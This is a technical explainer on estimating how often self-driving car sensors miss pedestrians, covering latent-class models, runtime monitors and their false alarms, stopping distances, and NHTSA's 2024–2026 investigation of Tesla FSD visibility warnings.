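| Disagreement between sensors | People whom most sensors reported | People whom most or all sensors missed |

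A camera on a drone or a lamp post can reveal some people who were hidden from the car, though Hoss and colleagues note that drones also have blind spots, under treetops and bridges. Researchers can also give a pedestrian a backpack with a precise satellite receiver, but the backpack changes how the pedestrian appears to the car's sensors. These methods work at a few test sites and can help engineers check the cheaper references, but they can't cover a whole fleet.

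### Two sensors and the people neither reported

Suppose a camera and a lidar observe the same streets for a week. The camera detects 950 pedestrians, the lidar detects 940, and both detect 900 of the same people, so together they find 990. Engineers can estimate how many people both sensors missed with a method ecologists use to estimate the number of fish in a lake from two catches.

Of the 940 people reported by the lidar, the camera found 900, or 95.7%. If the camera is just as good at finding the people the lidar missed, its 950 pedestrians are 95.7% of everyone who was there. The total is then

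$$N = \frac{950 \times 940}{900} \approx 992,$$

so both sensors missed about two people, or 0.22% of the total.

The camera is probably worse at finding people the lidar missed than people the lidar found. A woman half hidden behind a parked car appears as only a few pixels in the camera image and a few points in the lidar scan, so if one sensor misses her, the other is more likely to miss her too. The log would contain the same three numbers if 20 people had been missed by both sensors, but there would then be 1,010 pedestrians and a joint miss rate of 1.98%, about nine times the estimate.

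The method's estimates for each sensor on its own are much more accurate. It puts the camera's miss rate at 4.3% (the true rate is 5.9%) and the lidar's at 5.3% (the true rate is 6.9%). An engineer can therefore use it to judge roughly how good each sensor is, but not how many people the car missed altogether.

The size of the error depends on the correlation between the sensors' misses, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if the sensors always miss the same people. Twenty shared misses correspond to a correlation of only 0.26. If the correlation were 0.60, the same three counts would imply about 82 people missed by both.

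The calculation also assumes that every report is correct and that the software matches the reports properly. If the camera reports a man on a poster, the software counts him as a person the lidar missed. If the software fails to match the camera and lidar reports of the same woman, it counts her as two people and records a miss against each sensor.

### Latent-class models

A latent-class model allows for false alarms as well as misses. *Silence Is Not Assurance* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) traces the approach to a 1980 paper by Hui and Walter on medical tests. Doctors often have several imperfect tests for a disease and no perfect one to check them against. The model treats the patient's true condition as a hidden, or latent, class and estimates each test's error rates from how often their results agree. In a car, the hidden class could be whether a patch of road contains a pedestrian.

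Let $\pi$ be the share of patches with a pedestrian. A sensor's sensitivity is the probability that it reports a pedestrian who is there, and its specificity is the probability that it correctly reports an empty patch. For sensor $i$, let $a_i$ be the probability of the report it gave if a pedestrian is there, and $b_i$ the probability of the same report if the patch is empty. If the sensor reported someone, $a_i$ is its sensitivity and $b_i$ is one minus its specificity. If it reported nobody, $a_i$ is one minus its sensitivity and $b_i$ is its specificity. As long as the errors are independent once the true state of the patch is fixed, the probability of the whole pattern of reports is

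$$\Pr(\text{pattern}) = \pi \prod_i a_i + (1-\pi)\prod_i b_i.$$

The computer starts with guesses for all the rates and uses them to calculate the probability that a pedestrian is present for each pattern. It then revises the rates to fit those probabilities and repeats both steps until the numbers barely change.

Suppose the current guesses are that 5% of patches contain a pedestrian, and that each of three sensors misses 5% of pedestrians and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty patches. If the camera and lidar report a pedestrian and the radar doesn't, the probability that one is there is 96%, so the computer counts 0.96 of a miss against the radar. If all three report nothing, the probability is about 7 in a million, but this figure depends almost entirely on the assumption that the sensors miss pedestrians independently. If darkness or some other common cause made all three miss the pedestrian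 in 0.2% of encounters, the probability would be 17 times as high.

The rates are identifiable if the data can determine them. With $k$ sensors there are $2^k$ possible patterns, whose shares must add up to 1, so the data supply $2^k - 1$ independent numbers. The model has $2k + 1$ unknowns. Two sensors are too few, because they supply three numbers for five unknowns. The calculation with the camera and lidar worked only because it assumed there were no false alarms. Three sensors supply seven numbers for seven unknowns, which is just enough if each sensor does better than chance.

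Two sensors can also be enough if engineers compare two places with different numbers of pedestrians, such as a suburb and a city centre. The comparison gives six numbers for six unknowns, provided the sensors' error rates are the same in both places. The rates may well differ, because people in a crowd hide each other.

With three sensors, estimating the rates uses up every number, so none is left to test whether the errors are independent. A fourth sensor leaves six spare numbers, enough to reveal some kinds of dependence. But if no sensor can detect a certain group of pedestrians, those people produce the same pattern of reports as an empty road, and adding more sensors with the same weakness won't get them counted.

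### From synthetic data to real recordings

Researchers at the Technical University of Munich and Audi have taken this idea furthest for self-driving cars. *Reliability Assessment of Safety-Critical Sensor Information* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2019) presents a method that compares redundant sensors to learn how reliable they are and how their errors depend on each other. In tests on synthetic data, the method found the correct reliabilities whenever it was given an adequate statistical model of the errors. Ordinary cars with drivers and standard sensors could then collect the data, without special reference equipment. Berk and colleagues say the main challenge is checking that the chosen model is adequate without a reference. This is a large reservation, because the researchers created the errors in the synthetic data and so knew how they depended on each other.

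*Validating an Approach to Assess Sensor Perception Reliabilities without Ground Truth* (2021) later tested the method on real data, comparing its estimates with human labels and high-resolution lidar in an area that five sensors covered. The estimates had the right order of magnitude but did not match the labelled rates exactly. That may be accurate enough to discover that a sensor is ten times worse than its supplier claims, but it isn't accurate enough for the indicator in the earlier example, where 10 late detections were acceptable and 21 refuted the safety claim.

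*Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (Kryda, Qiu and colleagues, 2023) applied a similar method to data from Waymo. It converted the object lists into a map that shows only whether each area contains an object. Some estimates were close to the true reliabilities, but the results were not robust to changes in the parameters. Without labels, an engineer could not tell which parameters had produced the close estimates.

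### How much testing redundancy can save

Engineers care about dependence partly because independent subsystems would need far less testing. Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that if two independent subsystems can each detect other road users, testing them separately could require about 28,700 times less data than testing the whole system.

Researchers tested the assumption that networks make independent errors by training image classifiers on small academic datasets of handwritten characters and everyday objects. Even when the networks had different training data, architectures and starting weights, the correlation between their errors was close to 0.60. When errors are rare, a correlation that high means the second network is wrong in about 60% of the cases where the first is wrong, so adding it removes only about 40% of the errors. The researchers could train the networks to bring the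 correlation down to zero, but this made the individual networks less accurate.

Giving each network a different two-dimensional view of the same three-dimensional digit, to imitate different sensors, helped more. It lowered the correlation, but not by enough to achieve the full saving. These are toy experiments, and a real lidar and camera differ more than two views of a digit do. The experiments show that independence needs evidence, but the figure of 0.60 can't be transferred to a car.

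Even a much weaker correlation matters. *Absicherung der Umfeldwahrnehmung von hoch- und vollautomatisierten Fahrzeugen* (Berk, Schubert and colleagues, 2018) describes a model of voting sensors with correlated errors. Under this model, a correlation of 0.1 would raise the miss rate of the two-out-of-three vote in the earlier example from 0.03% to 0.29%. The paper lists the dependence between different sensor technologies among the problems still unsolved at the time.

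BMW had to deal with this problem to sell cars with its first Level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. The engineers divide the risk into hazard scenarios, such as another vehicle intruding into the lane. For each scenario, they estimate how well the sensors perform under the conditions that affect them, and then simulate how often someone would be hurt.

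A simplified example in the paper concerns pedestrians. Three sensors meet 1,000 representative pedestrians and miss 0, 1 and 2 of them. To allow for the limited data, the researchers estimate each failure probability as

$$\hat{p} = \frac{\text{failures} + 1}{\text{encounters} + 2},$$

which gives about 0.1%, 0.2% and 0.3%. If the failures are independent, a two-out-of-three vote fails about 1.1 times in 100,000 encounters. Reaching the same estimate by testing the complete system would take about 100,000 successful stops, or a hundred times as much data.

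Most of that confidence comes from the independence assumption. If the vote never failed in the 1,000 encounters, applying the same formula to the vote gives a failure probability of 0.1%, about 90 times the estimate from the separate sensors. The example doesn't specify whether the one person the second sensor missed was also among the two the third sensor missed. If so, the vote failed once in the test.

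Werling and colleagues call this a first analysis and then model common causes explicitly. Where engineers can identify a shared cause, they split the data by that cause and estimate failure rates for each part. Suppose two sensors each miss 1% of pedestrians in dry weather and 10% in rain, and that 10% of encounters happen in rain. Each sensor then misses 1.9% overall, and multiplying the overall rates gives a joint miss rate of 0.036%. Calculating the joint rate separately for dry weather and rain, then averaging the two in proportion to how many encounters happen in each, gives 0.109%, about three times as high.

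Splitting the data this way is better than treating it all as one set, but it leaves less data for each condition. Of 1,000 encounters, only about 100 would be in rain, and even if a sensor missed nobody in them, the formula could not support a claimed failure rate below about 1%. The split also corrects only for known causes of dependence, and Werling and colleagues acknowledge that the remaining dependence is hard to estimate because failures are rare.

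BMW also monitors its customers' cars after release. The paper gives the example of a team that works around the clock to analyse every emergency manoeuvre in the fleet. But if all of a car's sensors missed a pedestrian, the car would not make such a manoeuvre in response, so this kind of monitoring can't replace an estimate of shared misses.

### Lane-keeping systems that stay silent

In October 2026, Yang and colleagues used a latent-class model to study lane keeping assist in production cars. This system steers a car back towards the middle of its lane while a person remains responsible for driving, and the dashboard shows whether it detects the lane markings. The researchers wanted to know how often the dashboard still shows "detected" when the markings have become hard to perceive. They had no access to the manufacturers' software and no labels for the true state of the markings.

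They used 39,800 seconds of driving, about 11 hours, in 13 models from Toyota and Lexus, Hyundai, and Honda. The recordings came from a collection of difficult drives. For each second, the researchers compared the following signals:

1. The status that the car displayed, which they read from its internal data network.
2. The confidence of a separate camera system on the windscreen, which counted as low below 0.5.
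3. Whether the driver steered hard within the next three seconds.

The model estimated that the markings were hard to perceive in 13% of the seconds. The dashboard showed "not detected" in only 47% of those seconds (95% interval 34% to 62%). The figure was 44% for Hyundai, 46% for Toyota and 79% for Honda, although the sample included only one Honda model. The dashboard gave no warning in half of the periods when the separate camera had low confidence for at least two seconds.

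When the camera's confidence was low but the dashboard reported nothing wrong, and the driver was not actively steering, the car's position in the lane also varied about 60% more than when both systems detected the markings. The researchers acknowledge that they measured this position with the same windscreen camera, whose readings are noisier when its confidence is low, but point out that the difference was just as large on clear markings and in daylight.

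The estimate that the dashboard misses 47% of degraded seconds depends heavily on the windscreen camera. The camera's confidence was low in 80% of the seconds the model classed as degraded and in only about 1% of the others, so the hidden class nearly matches the camera's confidence reading. Using the camera alone as the reference gives 45%. Yang and colleagues also tested the case where the dashboard and the camera tend to make the same errors. The estimate fell to between 39% and 45%, so their conclusion that the dashboard misses about half of the degraded seconds still held.

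That check did not cover a possible link between the camera and the driver. The camera's confidence was low more often in bends, where drivers also steer harder. Hard steering followed silent seconds about four times as often as it followed seconds in which both systems detected the markings, but the difference disappeared once the researchers allowed for how sharp the bend was. The model may therefore have treated some bends as poor markings.

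For counting missed pedestrians, the most useful result is that outsiders can test a manufacturer's perception claims with a cheap extra camera and the car's own data. The 47% figure can't be used to estimate how many pedestrians a robotaxi misses. Lane markings are present on most roads most of the time, and the separate camera had low confidence in more than 4,000 of the seconds studied. Pedestrians in the car's path are much rarer, and an empty object list is usually correct. A pedestrian detector also has no dashboard light to warn that it may have missed someone, and a robotaxi has no driver whose reactions could serve as another signal. In a car with a driver, engineers could run the detector without letting it control anything and look for moments when the driver braked for someone the detector had not reported.

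### Labelling a random sample

People can measure how often all the sensors miss the same pedestrian by reviewing recordings of random stretches of driving, including those in which every sensor reported an empty road. The sensors can't reveal these misses, and a sample drawn from the pedestrians in the log would exclude them too.

The amount of work is manageable. As calculated earlier, if about 1,500 labelled encounters contain no shared miss, we can be 95% confident that such misses occur in fewer than 0.2% of encounters. If one short clip in twenty contains a pedestrian near the car's path, finding that many encounters means viewing 30,000 clips. At five minutes per clip and €15 an hour, the higher wage that Gottschalk and colleagues use, the work would take 2,500 hours and cost €37,500. Their trillion-euro estimate is much larger because it is for proving a tiny rate of fatal accidents,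 whereas this sample measures a miss rate.

In the example with the camera and lidar, a sample of 500 labelled pedestrians could easily show whether the independence estimate was right. Both sensors would be expected to miss about one of the 500 if it was, and about ten if the true rate was 2%.

Engineers can label more of the clips that are likely to contain misses, such as those recorded at night or in which the sensors disagree, as long as they correct for the uneven sampling afterwards. Suppose they label every clip in which the sensors disagree but only one in 1,000 of the rest. Each miss found in the rest then represents about 1,000 misses in the fleet, so finding one could change the estimate considerably. Almost all of those clips will show an empty road, and a company may be tempted to skip them to save money.

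The labels need checking too. Two people should examine each clip separately, without first seeing the car's object list, which might persuade them that the road was empty. Both could still miss a dark figure at the edge of the picture, so engineers should compare some of their labels with recordings from a roadside camera or a drone. If a regulator will rely on the result, someone outside the company should draw the sample.

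Yang and colleagues also propose human labelling as a next step for their lane-keeping study. Engineers can then compare the labels with a latent-class model's estimates, separately for rain, darkness and crowds. In conditions where the two agree, the model could provide estimates between rounds of labelling. Otherwise, engineers can use the labels to measure how often the sensors miss the same people and correct the model.

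## Do warnings come early enough and rarely enough?

Engineers can use labelled recordings to measure how often a detector misses people, but the results come too late for a person already in front of the car. Protecting that person depends on a runtime monitor, whose alarm is useful only if the car still has time to respond. False alarms must also be rare on ordinary streets, or the operator may weaken the response, as Uber did by making the car wait one second before acting. Adjusting the alarm threshold can't meet both requirements, because lowering it brings earlier alarms but also more false ones.

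### Safety gained and driving lost

Researchers usually score a monitor on how many of the detector's errors it catches and how often it raises an alarm over a correct output. These scores give a harmless miss the same weight as a deadly one. In *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022) propose judging a monitor by its effect on the car instead.

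Their method uses two totals. The safety return $S$ adds up how safe the situation is over the moments that follow a detection, and the mission return $M$ adds up the car's progress over the same moments. The researchers compare a car with the monitor, the same car without it, and an imaginary car with perfect perception, and average the differences over representative situations:

$$
\begin{aligned}
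\text{safety gain} &= \operatorname{mean}\,(S_{\text{monitor}} - S_{\text{no monitor}})\\
\text{residual hazard} &= \operatorname{mean}\,(S_{\text{perfect}} - S_{\text{monitor}})\\
\text{availability cost} &= \operatorname{mean}\,(M_{\text{no monitor}} - M_{\text{monitor}})
\end{aligned}
$$

Safety gain is the part of the unmonitored detector's hazard that the monitor removes, and residual hazard is the part that remains. Availability cost is the amount of driving that the monitor prevents. A monitor that prevents all driving has a perfect safety gain but is useless.

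The researchers ran a pedestrian test in the CARLA simulator to show how much the choice of score matters. A person steps out from between parked cars, and an emergency braking system stops the car if a camera detector reports someone in a danger zone ahead. A monitor also stops the car if the image loses too much contrast, as in fog, or if the detector's boxes change implausibly from one frame to the next. The researchers ran the scene 53 times with smoke, sun flare, rain and other disturbances, and scored the monitor in two ways.

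| What the score counts | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector errors, frame by frame | 0.187 | 0.060 | 0.065 |
| Collisions and time spent driving | 0.075 | 0.075 | 0.800 |

The monitor caught about three-quarters of the faulty frames and raised needless alarms in only 6.5% of all frames. But it prevented only half of the collisions that would otherwise have ended about 15% of the runs, and it cut driving time by 80%.

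The loss is large because an alarm in this simulation stopped the car for the rest of the run. If false alarms occurred at random in 6.5% of frames, the first would come after about 15 frames on average, and the rest of the 220-frame run would be lost. A real car would drive on after a false alarm, so the 80% figure overstates the loss. On the other hand, the simulated car stopped instantly, which made the monitor's alarms more useful than they would be on a road.

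False alarms can reduce safety as well as driving time. In another of the researchers' tests, a drone that has lost its position chooses a landing spot from a camera image, and a monitor can reject the candidates. If none is left, the drone cuts its motors and comes down by parachute wherever it is. The monitor's safety gain was 0.805 when scored on individual candidates, but 0.108 when scored on where the drone finally landed. For some images the latter gain was negative because the monitor had rejected a good spot. A false alarm can similarly endanger a car by making it brake hard in front of a lorry.

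Guerin and colleagues add that such scores hold only for the detector and driving conditions tested. Engineers have to recalculate them for each car, which is more work than quoting a benchmark result. Recalculating them also requires engineers to write down what they assume the car will do after an alarm.

### Why most alarms are false

Because serious misses are rare, most of a monitor's alarms can be false even if it catches most misses and rarely raises an alarm on a good frame. Suppose a camera delivers 10 frames a second, or 36,000 an hour, and 1% of them contain a serious miss. A monitor that catches 90% of these and raises a false alarm on 5% of the other frames would give 324 true alarms an hour, from 360 bad frames, and 1,782 false ones, from 35,640 good frames. Only about 15% of its alarms would be true.

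In general, if $\pi$ is the share of frames with a serious miss, $d$ the share of these that the monitor catches and $a$ its false-alarm rate, the share of alarms that are true is

$$\frac{d\,\pi}{d\,\pi + a\,(1-\pi)}.$$

This monitor is right in 95% of all frames, but a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right in 99% of them, so accuracy is a misleading measure here. It is more useful to look at how often a passenger or driver would experience an alarm. This monitor raises 2,106 an hour, or one every 1.7 seconds.

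The false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.9% for half of the alarms to be true, and to about 0.003% to limit false alarms to one an hour. At a setting that caught half of the frames with errors, the lidar monitor TRIM also raised alarms in 24% of the good frames. Research monitors of this kind therefore raise far too many false alarms to trigger the brakes on their own.

Improving the detector lowers the share of alarms that are true. If only one frame in 10,000 contains a serious miss, the same monitor gives about three true alarms an hour and 1,800 false ones. Fewer than one alarm in 500 would be true, although the car would be much safer than before. Engineers who improve a detector must therefore also improve its monitor to keep that share from falling.

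Alarms are better counted by episode than by frame, because a driver who gets ten in one second experiences them as one. Engineers can have the car respond only to alarms that persist, such as those that last three frames in a row. If false alarms were independent from frame to frame, three in a row would occur with a probability of 0.05³, or about four or five times an hour instead of 1,782. The real reduction would be smaller because false alarms are rarely independent. A wet bush that looks like an obstacle in one frame usually looks like one in the next. The rule also delays the car's response by two frames, or 0.2 seconds.

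### Fourteen metres for every second

A car that travels at speed $v$, waits for a time $t$ and then brakes at a constant rate $b$ covers the distance

$$vt + \frac{v^2}{2b}$$

before it stops. At 50 km/h, or 13.9 metres per second, braking at 7 m/s² takes about 14 metres, and each second of delay adds another 14. The delay includes everything between the moment the hazard becomes visible and the moment the brakes bite: recognising the problem, deciding that it is real, issuing an alert, and waiting for whoever or whatever responds to it.

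The following figures are for a pedestrian standing 30 metres ahead.

| Delay before braking | Distance needed to stop | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 seconds | 21 metres | Stops 9 metres short |
| 1 second | 28 metres | Stops 2 metres short |
| 1.5 seconds | 35 metres | Hits her at 29 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 42 metres | Hits her at 46 km/h |

Braking half a second later turns a stop into a collision at 29 km/h, and after two seconds braking makes hardly any difference. The average delay of a monitor's warnings is therefore a poor measure of safety. A monitor that usually needs half a second but takes two seconds in one case out of ten would warn too late in that one case.

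A warning about conditions can come earlier than a warning about one person. Fog or a low sun can weaken a camera for minutes before anybody steps into the road, so a monitor that recognises the fog can slow the car in advance. Suppose the detector can find people only within 40 metres in fog. If braking starts after one second, the car can stop within that distance from about 64 km/h. If a human has to respond and takes two and a half seconds, the speed has to be below about 43 km/h. A car that enters the fog at 80 km/h needs its warning well before anyone comes into view, because a warning that arrives with the obstacle is too late to help.

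### The investigation of Tesla's visibility warnings

NHTSA is examining this kind of warning in about 3.2 million Teslas with Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD. FSD can steer, brake and follow a route, but a driver must supervise it at all times, so it is driver assistance and not an automated driving system. It perceives the road only through cameras. When Tesla began to phase out radar in mid-2021, it introduced a degradation detection system, a runtime monitor meant to detect when the cameras' view is poor and alert the driver.

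NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE24031 on 17 October 2024. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2024) lists four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust while Tesla's FSD was in use. In one, on 28 November 2023, the car killed a pedestrian. The CarComplaints.com article *Feds Question Using Tesla FSD in Fog or Sun Glare* identifies that car as a 2021 Model Y.

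NHTSA first asked whether FSD responds properly to poor visibility. By March 2026 it had narrowed the alleged defect to the monitor's failure to detect a degraded state and warn the driver appropriately. NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which closed the preliminary evaluation, counts nine crashes, one fatal and another with an injury. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not recognise common conditions that impaired its cameras, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed further crashes in similar surroundings, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

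Tesla began developing an update to the monitor on 28 June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. Those crashes might still have happened, because an earlier alert helps only if the driver has time to act. As of March 2026, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had received it.

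The count of nine crashes may be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying and analysing crashes with FSD in a uniform way, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting during parts of the period. A company that can't search its recordings for "fog" or "glare" can't easily count the crashes that happened in those conditions. NHTSA learned of seven of the nine crashes from mandatory crash reports or the press, and of the other two from Tesla. It lists no complaints from owners in the case.

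On 18 March 2026 NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, EA26002, which covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. It extended its concern to the monitor "both as originally deployed and later updated", and added six recent incidents that may be related. The agency must take this step before it can seek a recall, as KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* explains, but the analysis can also end without one.

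If all nine crashes turn out to have happened as NHTSA describes, they would show that the warning sometimes comes too late, but not how often. Nobody outside Tesla knows how many times the monitor detected fog in time and the driver took over, because those drives don't produce crash reports. The crashes also don't show how often the monitor gave an alert on a clear day.

### What NHTSA asked Tesla in July 2026

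The agency's next step was to ask for those missing numbers. In a letter of 2 July, NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it divides the delay into parts much as an engineer would. For each kind and severity of poor visibility that makes FSD hand over control, Tesla must state how long passes

- from the moment the obscurity comes into view until the system recognises it,
- from recognition until the system decides to stay on or to disengage,
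- from the first detection until any alert to the driver, and
- from the alert until the system disengages.

For each crash in reduced visibility, Tesla must also give the time between the last such alert and the impact, and the car's speed at impact. NHTSA also wants Tesla to list the conditions the system cannot recognise at all, and to give the distances at which FSD detects and classifies objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare.

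Tesla must also supply the counts of correct alarms, false alarms and missed cases for two versions of the monitor, with their thresholds and the reasons for any change. For every FSD update since April 2023 that was meant to reduce needless braking or slowing in poor visibility, it must say whether the change also made the monitor miss more cases. This matters because raising one threshold can make a system more pleasant to use but less safe.

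In the letter, NHTSA also asks why a 2024 update changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime. A gentler alert could make sense if the old one was often wrong, since drivers learn to ignore false alarms. But a silent yellow message takes longer to notice, and a driver looking away from the screen may never see it. The reasons for the change are not public, so we can't tell which consideration mattered more.

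Tesla's position depends largely on the driver. Tesla states in a footnote on its website that FSD requires active supervision and doesn't make the car autonomous. An attentive driver can see fog through the windscreen without a warning. Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions* quotes a post in which Elon Musk defended the removal of radar. He wrote that cameras had become so good that radar made the combined signal noisier, and that people also drive with eyes. On an earnings call in April 2025, Tesla said that a technique called direct photon counting eliminates the degradation that glare causes.

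A second sensor that produces many ghosts adds false alarms, so the argument about noise has merit, but it doesn't apply to fog, where radar works better than a camera. Drivers can supervise well only if they know when the system needs supervision. They can see the sun, but they can't see whether it has blinded a camera, which has a different position and lens from their eyes. NHTSA suspects that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that FSD was impaired or that they were responsible for avoiding the hazard. It has asked Tesla to explain public statements that play down the need for supervision, including Musk's claim that FSD "can operate in all conditions".

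Tesla's answer was due on 12 August 2026. News coverage up to early December mentions no published reply, no recall and no NHTSA finding of a defect. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, which is strongly critical of the company, says the agency usually finishes an engineering analysis within 18 months. For this one, that would mean by about September 2027.

Version 15 of Tesla's Full Self-Driving software reached some drivers in November 2026. It no longer shows a menu asking drivers why they took over, according to Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026). The answers could have helped Tesla find late warnings, but they were unreliable because many owners were so annoyed by the menu that they pressed "Critical" every time.

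### What the car should do after an alarm

How early and how rare an alarm must be depends on what it triggers. False alarms are more acceptable if the alarm only displays a warning on a screen than if it brakes the car hard.

Warning the driver is the least disruptive response, but also the slowest. The driver has to notice the alert, look up, work out what is wrong and brake. At 50 km/h, a car travels 28 metres during a two-second response before it starts to slow. The driver must also be awake. Soha's *Hàng loạt tài xế Tesla ngủ gật, mặc xe tự lái*, a Vietnamese report on an investigation by NBC News, describes dozens of videos of people apparently asleep in moving Teslas, 17 of them posted in 2026. Videos that people choose to post can't show how common this is, but a silent message would have been useless to those drivers.

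A robotaxi may have no driver to warn. Tesla began commercial service with its Cybercab in Austin on 3 September 2026, and the car has no permanent steering wheel or pedals, according to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026). The agency opened that audit to examine how Tesla certified the car, not how well it drives in conditions such as fog. Any monitor in such a car has to trigger a response that the car can carry out by itself.

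Slowing down is often the best of these responses. With one second of delay, a car needs 28 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only about 13 from 30 km/h. Driving at 30 km/h instead of 50 for ten seconds delays a passenger by about four seconds, so ten false alarms an hour would add well under a minute to the trip. At 1,782 false alarms an hour, the car would drive at 30 all day. Slowing down suits alarms that warn only of bad conditions or that someone may be missing from the object list, because it helps wherever the person is.

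Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026) reports that NHTSA closed a four-year-old inquiry into unexpected braking in 695,000 Teslas because it had found little demonstrated hazard. This supports the view that some false alarms are acceptable. The evidence is weaker for driverless cars, which have no driver to press the accelerator when the car brakes needlessly.

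A full stop best protects someone directly ahead, but engineers have good reason to require stronger evidence before the car makes one, because other drivers may run into the back of it. If a robotaxi stops in its lane because fog has obscured its cameras' view, the drivers behind can't see it either, and it endangers them. Pulling over slowly would be safer if its remaining sensors allow it. But even pulling over can be wrong when the software has misjudged the situation, as happened with the Cruise car in San Francisco.

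Remote help is too slow to stop a car from hitting a pedestrian. If an operator needs ten seconds to open the video and understand it, a car at 50 km/h travels 139 metres in that time. The operator also relies on the car's cameras, so glare that hides a pedestrian from the detector may hide them from the operator too. Remote staff are more useful once a car has slowed or stopped and must decide whether to continue. Even then, false alarms take up a lot of staff time. If each car in a fleet of 500 made two requests an hour, and each request took three minutes to handle, the work would keep 50 people busy. Fog over the city could trigger several hundred requests at once.

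Engineers can combine these responses by giving one monitor several thresholds. A weak alarm slows the car, and a strong or persistent one stops it. Engineers can then tune each threshold separately, weighing the safety it adds against the availability it takes away. Slowing the car also leaves more time to check whether the alarm was real, which eases the conflict between warning early and warning rarely more than a better threshold could.

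### The figures that would settle the question

No company is known to have published the data an outsider would need to judge its warnings. The most useful figures would be the delay between the start of a hazard and the alarm, and the number of false alarms per hour, both given separately for glare, fog, dust, rain and darkness. An overall average would mostly reflect clear days, when the monitor has almost nothing to detect.

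The warning delays and the false alarm rate have to come from the same software at the same alarm threshold. Otherwise a company could report the short delays of a sensitive threshold and the few false alarms of an insensitive one. The delay figure should also account for hazards that triggered no alarm, which a simple average leaves out. The time each hazard began has to come from a source other than the monitor, such as people who review a random sample of foggy drives.

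A moderate sample is enough. By the same arithmetic as for a clean driving record, 300 foggy episodes without a late alarm would give 95% confidence that the alarm is late in fewer than about 1% of such episodes. "Late" should be defined in advance, for example as too late for the car to stop within the distance at which it can still detect a person. For false alarms, a few hundred hours of ordinary driving would be enough to distinguish a rate of one an hour from ten an hour.

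In its letter, NHTSA asks Tesla for most of this information, including the intervals, the thresholds, the error counts and monthly mileage with and without FSD. It doesn't ask for false alarms per hour, though Tesla could calculate that rate from its logs. The agency may therefore soon be able to judge whether the warnings come early enough. The public may have to wait longer, because Tesla can claim its answers are confidential business information and file a redacted public version.

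## Does the evidence survive a software update or a new city?

Any figures that Tesla gave NHTSA by the August 2026 deadline describe software older than version 15, which reached drivers that November. All evidence from the field concerns one version of the software, on certain streets and in certain weather, but companies update often and expand into new cities. If each update voids the old evidence, a fleet that keeps improving may never have a record long enough to judge, but counting that evidence in full could let a company install a new network and claim the old one's safety record.

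### Starting the count again

Strictly speaking, a changed network is a new component, so its count of safe miles starts at zero. When engineers add pictures of people under umbrellas and retrain the network, any of its weights can change, which can also change how it responds to people without umbrellas. In conventional software, an engineer can often show that a repair to one module doesn't affect the others, but nobody can show this for a neural network by inspecting its weights.

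Taken literally, this answer would leave each software version with too few miles to establish that it has a lower rate of fatal crashes than human drivers. Waymo's cars drove about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. If the company released a new version every six weeks (an invented figure), each version would drive about 23 million miles. Even if there were no fatal crash in that distance, the 3/n rule would let us conclude only that the rate was below 13 per 100 million miles, twelve times the human rate in the RAND report.

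At the rate in the same report, human driving would lead to about 18 reported injuries in 23 million miles. If a software version prevented four-fifths of them, the difference would be clear before the next version replaced it. The strict answer is therefore practical for frequent events such as injuries, but not for rare ones.

Resetting the count also erases failures, so a company could clear a bad record by updating its software. Zhao and colleagues point out that a fatal crash may force a redesign that makes the fatality data obsolete. An assessor can reasonably be stricter about failures than about clean miles, and count past failures against the new version until the company shows that it has fixed their cause.

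### What old miles need before they count

Evidence from earlier driving carries over in part if there are good reasons to believe that the new version is no worse, but new driving evidence is needed as updates accumulate. Suppose engineers are 95% sure that the old version's failure rate was below some limit, and 95% sure that the new version is no worse. They can then be at least 90% sure that the new version is below the limit too. After ten such updates without fresh evidence, their confidence would fall to about 57%, assuming the judgements are independent.

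The claim that an updated system is "no worse" than the old one needs an argument. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), funded by the British defence laboratory Dstl, wrote templates for safety arguments, including one for systems that change over time. It separates the claim that the agreed change is adequate from the claim that the company implements and deploys it correctly. Their method also has engineers search for "defeaters", which are reasons why a claim might not hold. For a retrained detector, an obvious defeater is that it finds more people overall but fewer of those close to the car.

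One reason for carrying evidence over is that part of the car has not changed. The simple safety channel that Zhao and colleagues recommend might keep the whole car's failure rate roughly constant while the perception network changes. They call this only a first approximation, because a new network changes which failures the channel has to catch. Suppose the old network missed one pedestrian in 1,000 and the channel overlooked one in 100 of those, so both missed one in 100,000. The new network misses only one in 2,000, but these are people lying on the road or half behind a hedge, and the channel overlooks one in ten of them. Both now miss one pedestrian in 20,000, five times as many as before, even though the network alone misses half as many.

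Engineers can look for such changes with regression tests, running the new version on recorded scenes that the old one handled correctly. The tests are cheap to repeat because people need to label each scene only once. They work better for perception than for planning, because a recording can't show how a pedestrian would have reacted if the car had braked earlier. They also become less informative if engineers keep adjusting the network until it passes the same scenes, because the results are then a poorer guide to how it will perform on new scenes.

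A silent trial run, often called shadow mode, tests the new software version in live traffic while the old version keeps control of the car. The new version receives the sensor data and produces a list of the objects it detects. Software compares this list with the old version's, and people review the disagreements to remove false alarms.

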